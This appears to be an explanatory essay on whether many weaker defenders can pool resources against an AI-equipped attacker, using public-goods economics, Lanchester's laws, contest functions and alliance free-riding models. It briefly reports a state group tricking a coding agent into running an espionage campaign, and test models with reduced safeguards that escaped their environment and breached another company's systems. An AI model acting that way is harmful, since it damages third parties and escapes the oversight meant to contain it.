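# Collective defense by many weaker actors against a stronger, AI-equipped opponent

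## What pooled defense means and who would need it

Pooled defense is any arrangement in which several actors combine resources, information, tools or mutual aid to protect themselves. Suppose thirty hospitals, utilities and small states all run the same software, and one opponent has an artificial intelligence (AI) system that finds flaws in it faster than any of them can. This opponent is the capability leader, the single actor with the most capable AI. If it finds a flaw first, it may be able to get into all thirty, but a repair that any one of them obtains can protect the others too. The question is whether the thirty can hold off the capability leader together when none of them could do so alone.

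Security specialists call such a flaw a vulnerability: a defect in software that an attacker can use, for example to read files or take control of a machine. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch yet. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, instead defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a previously unknown flaw, but the two definitions usually cover the same flaws, since nobody writes a patch for a flaw that only the attacker knows about. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes a race between defenders and attackers to find the same flaws. When attackers win, the flaw stays open for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 even after someone detects an attack, according to figures that Mosk cites.

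Organizations as weak as the thirty are common. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls them "trailing-edge organizations". They depend on old software, leave security jobs understaffed and install patches late. The paper cites British government figures showing that 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a second check at login) and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Murphy and Stone think such neglect was roughly rational while skilled attackers were scarce, and that AI removes the scarcity. A former White House cyber official told a conference that small American water utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who each cover several roles, according to MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026). Conference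 participants suggested pooling resources through shared services.

How disadvantaged these defenders are depends partly on the offense-defense balance, or how much each side must invest relative to the other to win. Murphy and Stone summarize a 2019 model by Garfinkel and Dafoe in which extra investment on both sides tends to help the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. The attacker can use any vulnerability the defender has missed, so a defender who has searched only a little remains exposed. But a fixed program has a finite number of vulnerabilities, and a thorough enough search can find them all. Thirty organizations that each search a little might therefore, by searching together, reach the level at which further investment helps them more than the attacker. Real programs change constantly, though, and updates introduce new flaws. The term is also used loosely.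 *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other uses, including the extent of damage and the difficulty of an attack, and questions whether it is very useful to ask which side the balance favors.

### Who would be defending against whom

Weaker states may need to defend themselves against a leading state. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) distinguishes producer states, currently the United States and China, from all other states, which depend on them to varying degrees. The two producers control about ninety percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. The dependent states include middle powers such as Canada, Japan, France and South Korea, which have real resources but do not lead in AI. If their defenses rely on foreign AI, they can lose them without being attacked. On 12 June 2026, the US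 Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, including users in allied countries. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

Hospitals and companies are more likely to face a state agency or criminal group using frontier AI that someone else built. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group, which it identified as Chinese, had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into running an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organizations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to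 check the output by hand because the model fabricated results.

Everyone else may also need protection from the leading developer, even if that developer means no harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment, had obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment and reject the idea that the models went rogue. That distinction matters for policy but makes little difference to the company whose systems were breached.

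The leading developer also decides who may use its best model for defense. Mosk recounts that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, one of the patching programs of 2026, began with a selected group of large US firms and left out independent researchers. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a fully closed model can leave defense dependent on a vendor's private choices. It points to trusted access as a middle course, in which the developer verifies who the defenders are and gives them capabilities it withholds from the public.

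### What the members pool, and whether sharing uses it up

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and nobody can shut people out of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives national defense as the paradigm. One person's use of a club good doesn't leave less for others either, but its owners can exclude non-members, as a cinema does. Much of what defenders pool is knowledge, which, according to the CORE Econ textbook chapter *Market successes and failures*, one person can use without using it up.

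When nobody can exclude non-payers from a shared benefit, it is tempting to free ride, which means enjoying the benefit while leaving others to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of two people deciding whether to fund a radio station, and the same numbers can describe two hospitals deciding whether to fund a shared warning service. Each hospital values the service at 100 and the service costs 150, so it is worth having because 100 + 100 exceeds 150. If both pay half, each gains 100 − 75 = 25. If only one pays, it loses 50 while the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get nothing. Each hospital does better by not paying, whatever the other does (100 against 25, or 0 against −50), so two self-interested hospitals end up without a service that both want.

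Pooled defense works through at least four mechanisms, and this problem affects some of them much more than others. In an alliance, states pool a promise to help one another against attack, along with the forces, money and specialists behind it. The promise can cover thirty members as well as three, because an attacker it deters attacks none of them. The help is limited, however, because specialists who are rebuilding one member's hospital network can't work on another's at the same time. An opponent that strikes many members at once may therefore use up the available help. These specialists often belong to a CERT or CSIRT, a team that handles computer security incidents for a country, sector or organization. An alliance can also decline to defend non-members, so its protection resembles a club good among states, though it remains a public good for the residents of each member state.

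Information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs, pool knowledge of threats within one sector, such as health care. A center collects information from its members, analyzes it and sends out warnings with recommended tools, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight*. The National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs* traces the idea to a US presidential directive of May 1998, after which the federal government asked each critical infrastructure sector to set up such a center. The council now has 28 member organizations. An ISAC's warning is a club good, because one member can use it without leaving less for the others and the center can restrict it to members.

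Information shared within a members-only defense group can also reach non-members. In the autumn of 2026, Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing center, alerted its members to attacks on refrigeration controllers, one of which had affected the French Blood Establishment, a major blood bank. NPR's journalists saw the bulletin, according to KJZZ's *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack* (2026), and four US government bodies published a fact sheet on threats to the same kind of equipment. Hospitals that had never joined the center could then read much of what they needed for free.

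Open-source security tools pool labor. Programmers write a scanner or a filter and publish the code, and anyone can run, copy or improve it. That makes the tool a public good, though the opponent can study it too. The scarce resource is the time of the maintainers, often volunteers, who decide what goes into an open-source project. Each hour they spend reviewing one contribution leaves less time for the others.

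Open-weight models extend the same practice to AI. Anyone can download and run the parameters of such a model, the numbers that make up the trained system, although two users cannot use the same chips at the same time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that supporters of these releases often argue that they let more researchers audit systems and find vulnerabilities together. It also describes the opposing concern that nobody can oversee or recall a model once it is released.

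Freely available models may also be less capable than closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American government assessment of July 2026, in which Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, tried to exploit 41 recent vulnerabilities in the browser engine V8. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most severe outcome, while the most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41. The testers had disabled the closed models' safeguards to measure their maximum ability, so ordinary customers would have got less from them.

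With patches, the members pool the work of finding and fixing vulnerabilities. If one hospital reports a vulnerability and the maintainer fixes it, the other twenty-nine can all use the same patch, but each has to install it. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) explains why that takes time. An organization may have to wait for a scheduled outage, test the patch first or update other software that interacts with it, and a vendor that has stopped supporting a product will never issue a patch. The risk usually rises once a vulnerability becomes public, because attackers are then more likely to build tools to exploit it. A free patch can therefore leave the slowest member in more danger than before until it installs the patch. This is one reason researchers who model pooled defense ask whether a group's protection depends on the total effort, the weakest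 member or the strongest.

### What it would mean to match the leader

Matching the leader could mean that the thirty build, buy or borrow AI as good as the opponent's. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that more than a handful of states could train models at the leaders' pace, given that staying at the frontier costs 2 to 3.5 times as much each year as the year before.

Denial requires less, because the opponent can keep its better AI as long as most of its attacks fail. CERT/CC, Carnegie Mellon University's coordination center for vulnerability reports, says the goals of vulnerability response include limiting the attacker's advantage and reducing the number of vulnerable installations as quickly as possible. A group can pursue both without owning a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI-run campaigns observed so far got in through familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems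 and default passwords, which is encouraging but describes only past attackers. Their article also cites Anthropic's report that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Routine security maintenance alone does not stop an attack through a flaw that nobody has patched.

"Most" also allows heavy losses. If the opponent attacks each of the thirty once, and each attack has a 90 percent chance of failing independently of the others, three members fall on average, and the chance that all thirty hold is about 4 percent (0.9 to the thirtieth power). If all thirty share software with a flaw, the outcomes are no longer independent, and all thirty may fall together.

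Defenders who plan for recovery assume that some attacks will get through and try to make them hardly worth the effort. In the French case, attackers raised defrost and temperature thresholds in cold storage rooms to dangerous levels, but the blood bank detected the activity in time to rescue its samples, KJZZ reported, so the attackers gained little. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* that this kind of resilience should become a central objective of US policy on AI security. Its case rests on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, which is informed opinion rather than measurement. Unlike denial, recovery cannot protect confidentiality, since no backup makes stolen medical records secret again.

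From here on, matching the leader means denial or recovery unless the sentence speaks of equal capability.

### Kinds of evidence

Nobody has tested the contest between the thirty and the leader directly, so the evidence is indirect. Formal models can establish when many weak defenders hold out, given assumptions about costs and behavior that may be wrong. Laboratory experiments test some of those assumptions on real people, who play short games for small sums. Alliances have faced real enemies, and NATO and Ukraine have faced them in computer networks, but those enemies lacked today's AI, and historians cannot rerun a war without the alliance to see what difference it made. Measurements of information sharing, a competition among automated repair systems run by the US defense research agency DARPA, and the patching programs of 2026 are closer to the technology, but each covers only part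 of the process of finding a flaw and protecting users from it. Mosk, for instance, can observe when vendors fixed vulnerabilities but not when users installed the fixes. Estimates of what middle powers could build together depend on prices that change every year, and studies of AI as a coordination tool mostly involve groups with far less at stake than a state under attack. Findings about pooled defense are therefore most reliable when a model explains why they should hold and real people have behaved accordingly.

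## Models of when many defenders can match one stronger attacker

How much weak defenders gain by working together depends on how their contributions combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three rules for this in 1983, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies them to computer security, using a walled city as an illustration. Under summation, the strength of a single wall depends on the combined work of everyone who builds it. Under the weakest-link rule, the wall varies in height, and its lowest point determines whether the city holds. Under the best-shot rule, the city has several walls, and only the highest matters. The rules give very different results for ten organizations facing one stronger attacker, even if all ten contribute fully.

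### Ten members under each rule

A denial-of-service attack floods a service with traffic until it stops responding, and defending against one depends largely on the defenders' combined filtering capacity. Suppose each of ten hospitals can filter 10 units of traffic and an attacker sends 90 units at one of them. Alone, that hospital goes offline. If the ten can route traffic through one another's filters, they have 100 units of capacity, which is enough to keep the service up during one such flood but not two at once.

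Finding a flaw is closer to the best-shot rule, because one discovery can lead to a fix that serves everybody. Weaker searchers can still add to the group's chances, although the strict rule counts only the best searcher, because searching involves luck and they sometimes find what a better one misses. If each of ten members independently has a 10 percent chance of finding a given flaw, the group finds it about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^10). To match a leader with a 90 percent chance, the group would need 22 such members, or 230 if each had only a 1 percent chance.

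If no member is capable of finding a flaw, pooling effort won't find it, however many members join. The most important question about the gap between leading and open-weight models is therefore whether it puts some flaws beyond every member's reach. The number of flaws also matters. Suppose a program has five flaws, any one of which would let the attacker in. If ten members together have a 0.65 probability of finding each flaw, and the finds are independent, they will find all five only about 12 percent of the time.

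Linked networks, in which an intruder who enters one can reach the rest, follow the weakest-link rule. If each of ten networks has a 95 percent chance of withstanding an attack, independently of the others, the chance that all ten withstand it is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. With twenty networks, the chance falls to about 36 percent. For all ten to have a 95 percent chance of holding, each would need about a 99.5 percent chance.

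The weakest-link rule also favors spending money on the weakest network. If nine networks each hold with probability 0.95 and the tenth with probability 0.5, the whole group holds 32 percent of the time. Raising the weak network to 0.95 increases that to 60 percent, while raising one of the strong networks to 0.99 increases it only to 33 percent.

Varian finds that when members differ in how easily they can provide security, larger groups are more reliable under summation, because they are more likely to include someone who can do the work easily, but less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because they are also more likely to include someone who finds it difficult. Many real tasks lie between the extremes. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) models "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, for which the smallest or largest contribution matters most but the others still have some effect.

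### Fighting together or one at a time

Hirshleifer's rules leave out whether the leader meets the members together or separately. Lanchester (1916), in *Aircraft in Warfare*, worked out why this can matter so much in battle. With guns, many soldiers can fire at the same target, so each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of its enemies. For a blue force of size b and a red force of size r, with soldiers of equal quality, this gives

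db/dt = −kr and dr/dt = −kb,

where k is the rate at which one soldier disables enemies. Multiplying the first equation by b and the second by r makes their right-hand sides equal. The squares of the two forces therefore shrink at the same rate, and b² − r² stays constant until one side is gone. This is Lanchester's square law: the strength of a force is the quality of its units times the square of their number.

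Suppose the leader has 10 units and ten defenders have 3 units each. If strength is the square of the number of units fighting together, the leader has a strength of 100 and the defenders' combined 30 units have a strength of 900. Fighting together, the defenders destroy the leader's force and lose fewer than two units, since √(900 − 100) is about 28. If the leader can fight them one after another, their total strength is only 10 × 3², or 90, and the leader defeats all ten with about 3 units left.

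In the formula, a force's strength is proportional to the quality of its units and to the square of their number. The leader's ten units would therefore each have to be nine times as effective to equal the thirty fighting together. Lanchester gives the example of a machine gun that does the work of sixteen rifles. Simple division suggests that 63 machine gunners could replace 1,000 riflemen, but an army would need 250, because the enemy can concentrate its fire on fewer men and each gunner survives for less time.

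Lanchester thought that older forms of combat followed a linear law. When soldiers fight hand to hand, each faces roughly one opponent at a time, and equally skilled sides lose about one for one. The ten small forces then have 30 units in total against the leader's 10, and whether they fight together or in turn, they destroy the leader's force and have 20 units left. But the leader would need only a threefold advantage in quality to match them, compared with ninefold under the square law.

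Real battles give these laws little support. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests on historical data. None could establish the square law, and none really established the linear law either. The tests overlap, however, and at least three use the 1943 battle of Kursk. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that neither law fitted either battle well. With suitable coefficients, both laws gave about the same result.

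Kursk also casts doubt on the assumption behind both laws that more soldiers inflict more losses. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) found that each side's losses there correlated more closely with its own numbers than with the enemy's. For most of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was unrelated to how many German soldiers were fighting. The paper also describes an earlier analysis that divided the battle into phases, such as attacks on prepared defenses and withdrawal. Lanchester's laws then explained about 80 percent of the variation in losses, but assuming an average loss rate for each phase worked equally well.

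The battle of Iwo Jima in 1945 is weak evidence for the square law, because other laws also fit it well. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, found that the square law accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the number of American troops in action. The linear law accounted for 90 percent, and a law in which losses depend only on a side's own numbers accounted for 94 percent.

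Lanchester's model fits attacks on software even less well. A blocked intrusion doesn't destroy the attacker's AI model or the people running it, so they can try again. The attacker can also use one technique against ten members at the same time without dividing its strength. But if one member detects an attack and shares an indicator (a technical trace such as an address or file fingerprint), the others can look for the same attack, and the technique loses much of its value. If the ten members keep such discoveries to themselves, the attacker can reuse each technique on all of them. This is the closest equivalent to fighting them one by one, but the analogy doesn't justify squaring the number of defenders.

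### Contests that the weaker side can win

In Lanchester's equations the stronger side always wins. Economists who want to allow for upsets use a contest success function, which turns each side's resources into a probability of winning. A common version, which Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares with an alternative, is

p = X^m / (X^m + Y^m).

Here p is the defenders' chance of success, X and Y are the resources of the defenders and the attacker, and m measures how strongly a resource advantage affects the result. With X = 10 and Y = 20, the defenders' chance is 10/30, or 33 percent, when m = 1, and 100/500, or 20 percent, when m = 2. As m approaches infinity, the chance approaches zero, and Hirshleifer notes that Lanchester's model is this limiting case.

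In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya interpret a low m as a noisy contest, in which luck matters more. Noise helps defenders only while they have fewer resources than the leader. If new members raise X to 30, the defenders' chance is 60 percent when m = 1 and 69 percent when m = 2, so they benefit from less noise.

The value m = 1 fits a simple race to find a flaw. Suppose both sides can find it, and each searches at a constant rate, with success coming at random. If the attacker searches twice as fast as the defenders combined, it finds the flaw first two times out of three, as the formula predicts with m = 1. The defenders would make the race even by doubling their combined search rate, assuming their searches don't overlap. This example doesn't cover contests decided by other things.

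Jia and colleagues describe a version of the formula that multiplies each side's effort by a weight, which can be used to represent better AI. If the leader's AI doubles the value of each unit of its resources, with X = 10, Y = 20 and m = 1, the defenders' chance of winning falls from 33 percent to 10/(10 + 40), or 20 percent.

Another version allows for a draw by adding a constant to the denominator. With a constant of 10, the defenders win 25 percent of the time, the attacker wins 50 percent, and the other 25 percent of contests are draws. For defenders who only need to keep the attacker out, a draw counts as a success, so they succeed half the time.

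These results depend on the ratio of the two sides' resources. Hirshleifer's alternative depends on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(Y − X))),

where k plays a role similar to that of m. With k = 0.04, defenders with 10 units against 20 succeed about 40 percent of the time. If both sides become ten times stronger, so that 100 faces 200, their chance falls to about 2 percent, whereas the ratio formula would leave it unchanged. Whether general progress in AI leaves a pool's position intact thus depends partly on which formula is closer to the truth. Hirshleifer suggests the difference form for conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors, and the ratio form for something nearer an idealized battlefield. Computer networks have features of both.

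Pooling can also change whether an attacker thinks an attack is worth the effort. In Varian's model of an attacker and a defender, the outcome depends on each side's cost per unit of effort divided by what it stands to gain. The attacker gives up if the defender's ratio is lower, but if the attacker's ratio is lower, it keeps attacking and the defender has to make as much effort as it can.

Suppose effort costs 1 on both sides, one hospital values its security at 5 and an attacker values breaking in at 20. The hospital's ratio of cost to value is 0.2 and the attacker's is 0.05, so the attacker persists. Ten hospitals that rely on one shared system value it at 50, which lowers their ratio to 0.02 and deters the attacker. But if breaking into the shared system gives access to all ten hospitals, it may be worth 200 to the attacker. The attacker's ratio then falls to 0.005, and the hospitals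 lose the advantage of pooling.

### When one member's breach reaches the rest

A network that withstands every direct attack can still be breached through a partner. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, analyze this problem using the example of an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but accepts transferred bags from airlines that don't. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 arrived this way, in a bag that started in Malta and passed through Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either airport.

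Kunreuther and Heal point out that computer networks are more dangerous in this respect, because a bomb explodes only once, while a virus can infect every machine it reaches. Suppose a hospital in a network of n members is safe from direct attack, but the other n − 1 members have no protection and each has a probability q of passing on an infection to it. The hospital is then infected with probability 1 − (1 − q)^(n−1). With ten members and q = 0.1, this is 61 percent. An airline in the same position faces a risk of about 10 percent, because a dangerous bag can be transferred to only one of the other nine airlines.

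Containment therefore matters more than the size of the group. Kunreuther and Heal contrast computer networks with apartment buildings, where a fire usually damages only nearby floors. If the hospital connects to only three of its nine partners, its risk falls from 61 percent to 27 percent. Shared logins and remote-access tools weaken containment, so a group that links its networks to defend them may increase its risk.

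Exposure to others can also make protection seem pointless. In Kunreuther and Heal's example, two organizations each stand to lose 1,000 in an attack. An unprotected organization has a 20 percent chance of being attacked directly and a 10 percent chance of passing an attack on to its partner. Protection costs 185 and stops only direct attacks. If the partner has bought protection, the organization should buy it too, since 185 is less than the 200 it would otherwise expect to lose. If the partner hasn't, the organization expects to lose 285 with protection, including its price, and 280 without. It is therefore stable for both organizations to buy protection or for neither to, but each is worse off by 95 if neither does.

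By investing in security, a small group may be able to lead everyone else to invest too, which leaves them all better off. In *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, Heal and Kunreuther describe the smallest coalition that can do this and show that it is also the cheapest. An alliance might therefore do better to pay for security in a few well-chosen organizations than to spread a small subsidy over all of them.

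### When every member uses the same tool

Most of the calculations above assume that members succeed or fail independently. But if all ten members search with copies of the same AI model, they may miss the same flaws. If they always miss the same flaws, the group's chance of finding a given flaw stays at 10 percent instead of rising to 65 percent, so members have good reason to use different tools.

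For linked networks, a shared tool can be an advantage. If ten networks each withstand 95 percent of attacks and always hold or fail together, the whole group withstands 95 percent of attacks, compared with 60 percent if they fail independently. In both cases, an average of half a network fails directly per attack. Failures are less frequent with a shared tool than with different tools, but each one takes down all ten networks instead of a few. Total failure is especially bad for members who rely on one another for help, because none of them can provide it.

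The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was a failure of this kind. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to the software that protects its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. The outage disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

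The outage shows how quickly a defect can spread through a shared tool, but not how well an opponent could exploit one, because no attacker was involved. Fast distribution is also valuable when an update contains an urgent fix. A group can test each update on a few members first, but the others then stay exposed for longer to any flaw the update repairs.

### Which rule fits which defensive task

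The three rules apply to different parts of the same defense:

| Task | Closest rule | What limits the group |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and writing a fix | Best-shot | Flaws beyond every member's ability |
| Installing the fix on linked networks | Weakest-link | The slowest member |
| Keeping an unpatched flaw secret | Weakest-link | The least discreet member |
| Absorbing floods of traffic | Summation | Total capacity |
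| Rebuilding damaged systems with shared specialists | Summation | How many members need help at once |

Inviting more members to search for flaws makes a discovery more likely, but it also makes a leak more likely before the flaw is patched. If each member independently has a 99 percent chance of keeping a flaw secret, a group of ten keeps it secret about 90 percent of the time and a group of a hundred only about 37 percent. A group can reduce this risk by letting many members search but telling few of them about a flaw until a fix exists.

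When a defense requires several tasks in sequence, the weakest stage limits what improvement elsewhere can achieve. Suppose ten members together find a flaw 65 percent of the time and, once they have a fix, all ten linked networks install it in time 60 percent of the time. The whole process then succeeds 39 percent of the time, and a perfect search would raise that only to 60 percent. If the networks aren't linked, a late installation endangers only the member responsible, so the weakest-link rule no longer applies.

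It does apply in another way if the attacker can choose its target. Suppose there are ten unlinked networks, and nine have a 95 percent chance of withstanding an attack while the tenth has a 50 percent chance. An attack on a randomly chosen network fails about 90 percent of the time, but an attacker who knows which network is weak succeeds half the time. Kunreuther and Heal's basic model treats the probabilities of attack as fixed, though they acknowledge that terrorists may respond to security measures. A capability leader could use AI to look for the weak member.

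The 65 percent figure counts a flaw as found even if the attacker found it first, and the race formula leaves out the time it takes to write and install a fix. The models also omit coordination, such as checking reports, agreeing on priorities and deciding whom to trust. When members duplicate work or wait for one another, ten of them contribute less than ten times what one could. Most of the calculations also assume that members contribute, but a member who expects someone else to find the flaw may decide not to look.

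## Models of free riding, burden-sharing and divide-and-rule

When members choose their own contributions to a common defense, they usually supply too little, and the member with the most at stake pays for most of it. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) derives both results from national self-interest. The theory was meant to explain why large NATO members spent a greater share of their income on defense than small ones, without assuming that Americans were more virtuous.

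Suppose three members share a defense of total size Q. Each pays for its own contribution q, and its payoff is

v·ln(Q) − q,

where v measures how much it values defense. An extra unit is worth v/Q to a member and costs it 1, so each member wants the total to reach v and no more. If the valuations are 6, 3 and 3, the large member wants a total of 6 and each small member wants 3. Once the large member has supplied 6, another unit is worth only 3/6 = 0.5 to a small member, so neither small member supplies anything.

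Together, the members value an extra unit at 6/Q + 3/Q + 3/Q = 12/Q, so the best total is 12. Each additional member with a valuation of 3 would raise the best total by 3 but leave the actual total at 6.

| Payoff | No alliance | Alliance, each member chooses | Total of 12, members pay 6, 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large member | 4.75 | 4.75 | 8.91 |
| Each small member | 0.30 | 5.38 | 4.45 |

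In this example, the large member gains nothing from the alliance, while the small members gain a great deal. Olson and Zeckhauser propose that members split the cost of additional units in proportion to what those units are worth to them. If the large member pays half of each unit and the small members a quarter each, all three want a total of 12. But the small members would then be worse off than when they paid nothing, so they have reason to refuse. The large member can remove that reason by paying for the first 6 units alone and splitting only the next 6. It then pays 9 and the small members pay 1.5 each, which leaves all three better off than under free riding (5.91 for the large member and 5.95 for each small one).

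The formula exaggerates how unequal the burden is, because it leaves out income effects. A country that gets free protection from its allies is in effect richer, and it may spend part of the gain on defense. Olson and Zeckhauser think that in all-out war a country may spend the whole gain on defense, and they point out that Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while American strength grew. Even then, the alliance's total defense spending remains too low. The large member is also in a weak bargaining position, because it would be hurt most if it carried out a threat to stop contributing.

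### Who determines the level of security

Varian applies the same reasoning to each of the three rules for combining effort. When security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost determines the level of security, and everyone else free rides. That member is not necessarily the one that can provide security at the lowest cost. For example, a hospital that cares a lot about a shared program may do all the work of securing it, even if a software company could do it for less.

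Under the weakest-link rule, the member with the lowest ratio determines the level. With valuations of 6, 3 and 3, the small members stop at 3 and the large member matches them, since going higher alone would achieve nothing. The best common level is 4, so free riding does less damage here than under summation. Identical members can reach the best level however many there are, but they can also get stuck at any lower level because no member benefits from doing more alone.

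Varian shows that members can avoid getting stuck by acting in sequence, since the first to act knows that the others will match it. Under summation, however, acting in sequence can reduce the total contribution. If the large member goes first and contributes nothing, the small members will supply 3 between them, so the total falls from 6 to 3. The large member's payoff is then 6·ln(3), or 6.59, compared with 4.75 if it supplies all 6 itself. It can secure this gain only by committing itself to contribute nothing, for example by fixing its budget for several years. Otherwise the small members can wait for it to contribute.

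Varian treats the best-shot rule as equivalent to summation, with the most motivated member doing all the work. With these valuations, however, another outcome is also stable. If a small member has already supplied 3, the large member gets 6.59 by relying on it and only 4.75 by doing a better job itself. The group may therefore depend on a weak searcher while a stronger one does nothing.

Adding searchers can even make a discovery less likely. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng 2005) shows that free riding can make a system with more backups less reliable. Suppose a search is certain to find a flaw, costs the searcher 1 and is worth 10 to every hospital. A hospital on its own always searches. If two hospitals decide without knowing what the other will do, searching and waiting are equally attractive to each when the other searches with a probability of 90 percent. If both search with that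 probability, nobody searches 1 percent of the time. With ten hospitals, the probability falls to 23 percent, and nobody searches about 8 percent of the time. A rota that names the searcher would solve this problem at almost no cost.

Varian also considers legal remedies. Under summation, a court can fine the member that could most cheaply have prevented a failure, and set the fine equal to the other members' losses. Under the weakest-link rule, it should set a standard of care and hold only the members who fall below it liable. A government can impose either remedy on its hospitals, but an alliance rarely has such power over its member states.

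### Private benefits

Members contribute more if contributing also brings them a benefit they don't have to share. Olson and Zeckhauser give the example of Portugal, which might raise troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola and also strengthen NATO by doing so. The economist Todd Sandler and his co-authors developed this idea into the joint-product model, in which one activity produces both a shared benefit and a private one. In cyber defense, the private benefit might be the experience a hospital's analysts gain while working on a shared problem.

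Suppose each member in the earlier example also gets a private benefit of ln(q) from its own contribution, a form that guarantees everyone contributes something. The small members supply 1.6 each and the large member 4.5, for a total of 7.7. The burden is much more even, but the best total has risen to 15, so the group still supplies only about half of what it should. If the private benefit is three times as large, the small members supply 3.9 each and the large member 5.5, for a total of 13.2, or 63 percent of the best total of 21.

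Olson and Zeckhauser conclude that distrust among allies need not weaken an alliance. Allies who fear one another may keep larger forces for their own protection, and those forces also deter the common enemy. But such allies coordinate less well, so each unit of force achieves less.

### Clubs, matching funds and conditional pledges

Being able to exclude non-payers lets a group give small members a reason to pay. In the table above, a small member does better by free riding (5.38) than by paying its share (4.45). If the group can shut it out, refusing to pay means defending itself alone for a payoff of 0.30, so it pays. Some proposals for AI treaties include this kind of inducement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews suggestions for an international research program, with pooled talent and resources, that would help attract signatories.

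Exclusion works less well for mutual defense. Olson and Zeckhauser note that once a treaty is signed, a large ally can no longer credibly threaten to abandon a small one that underpays, and letting the small one fall would strengthen the enemy. Linked hospitals face a similar problem if they deny a patch to a non-member, because an attacker could reach them through it.

Matching funds lower the price of contributing. If a government adds one unit for every unit that members pay for, the large member's cost per unit falls to 0.5, so it wants a total of 12. It pays for 6 units and the government pays for the other 6. The small members want a total of only 6, so they still pay nothing. The group reaches the total that is best for its members, but the government has paid for the entire increase.

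An assurance contract is a pledge that binds only if enough others make it. Treaties often contain a similar minimum-participation clause, which delays their entry into force until a set number of states have ratified them. Suppose ten hospitals want to set up an emergency team that needs six specialists. Lending a specialist costs a hospital 30, and a working team is worth 50 to each of the ten, including those that lend nobody. Without a contract, a hospital that commits early may lose 30 and get no team. If the pledge binds only when at least six hospitals sign, the possibilities for each one are:

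| Other hospitals that sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from not signing |
|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly five | 20 | 0 |
| Six or more | 20 | 50 |

The contract removes the risk of wasted effort but leaves the temptation to free ride. The team can go ahead with six signers and four free riders, but if five or more hospitals refuse to sign, there will be no team. The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed paying signers a bonus if too few others sign, which gives even those who expect the contract to fail a reason to sign but requires someone willing to fund the bonus.

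The hospitals could instead divide the cost of the six specialists equally, at 18 each, and require all ten to sign. Nobody can then free ride, because a single refusal leaves everyone without a team. Each hospital gains 32 by signing and nothing by refusing. But if each hospital independently has a 5 percent chance of missing the deadline for some unrelated reason, all ten sign only 60 percent of the time. A contract that required only six signatures would almost always take effect despite such accidents, provided that all ten meant to sign.

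### Breaking a coalition with separate deals

A leader that wants to stop a coalition can offer some of its members a separate deal. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) models a similar tactic, in which a monopolist asks its customers to promise not to buy from a new rival. If there are 100 customers and the rival needs 15 to produce efficiently, the monopolist must sign up 86. A customer who expects the others to sign also expects the rival to stay out of the market. It therefore expects to lose nothing by signing, and will do so for a very small payment.

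Critics had argued that such deals could not be profitable, because customers lose more from monopoly prices than the monopolist gains. Rasmusen and colleagues show how the monopolist can avoid paying for that loss. In one of their examples, monopoly costs each of 100 customers 14 and earns the seller 10 per customer. The seller needs 90 customers to sign. Fully compensating those 90 would cost 1,260, but the monopoly would earn only 1,000 from all 100.

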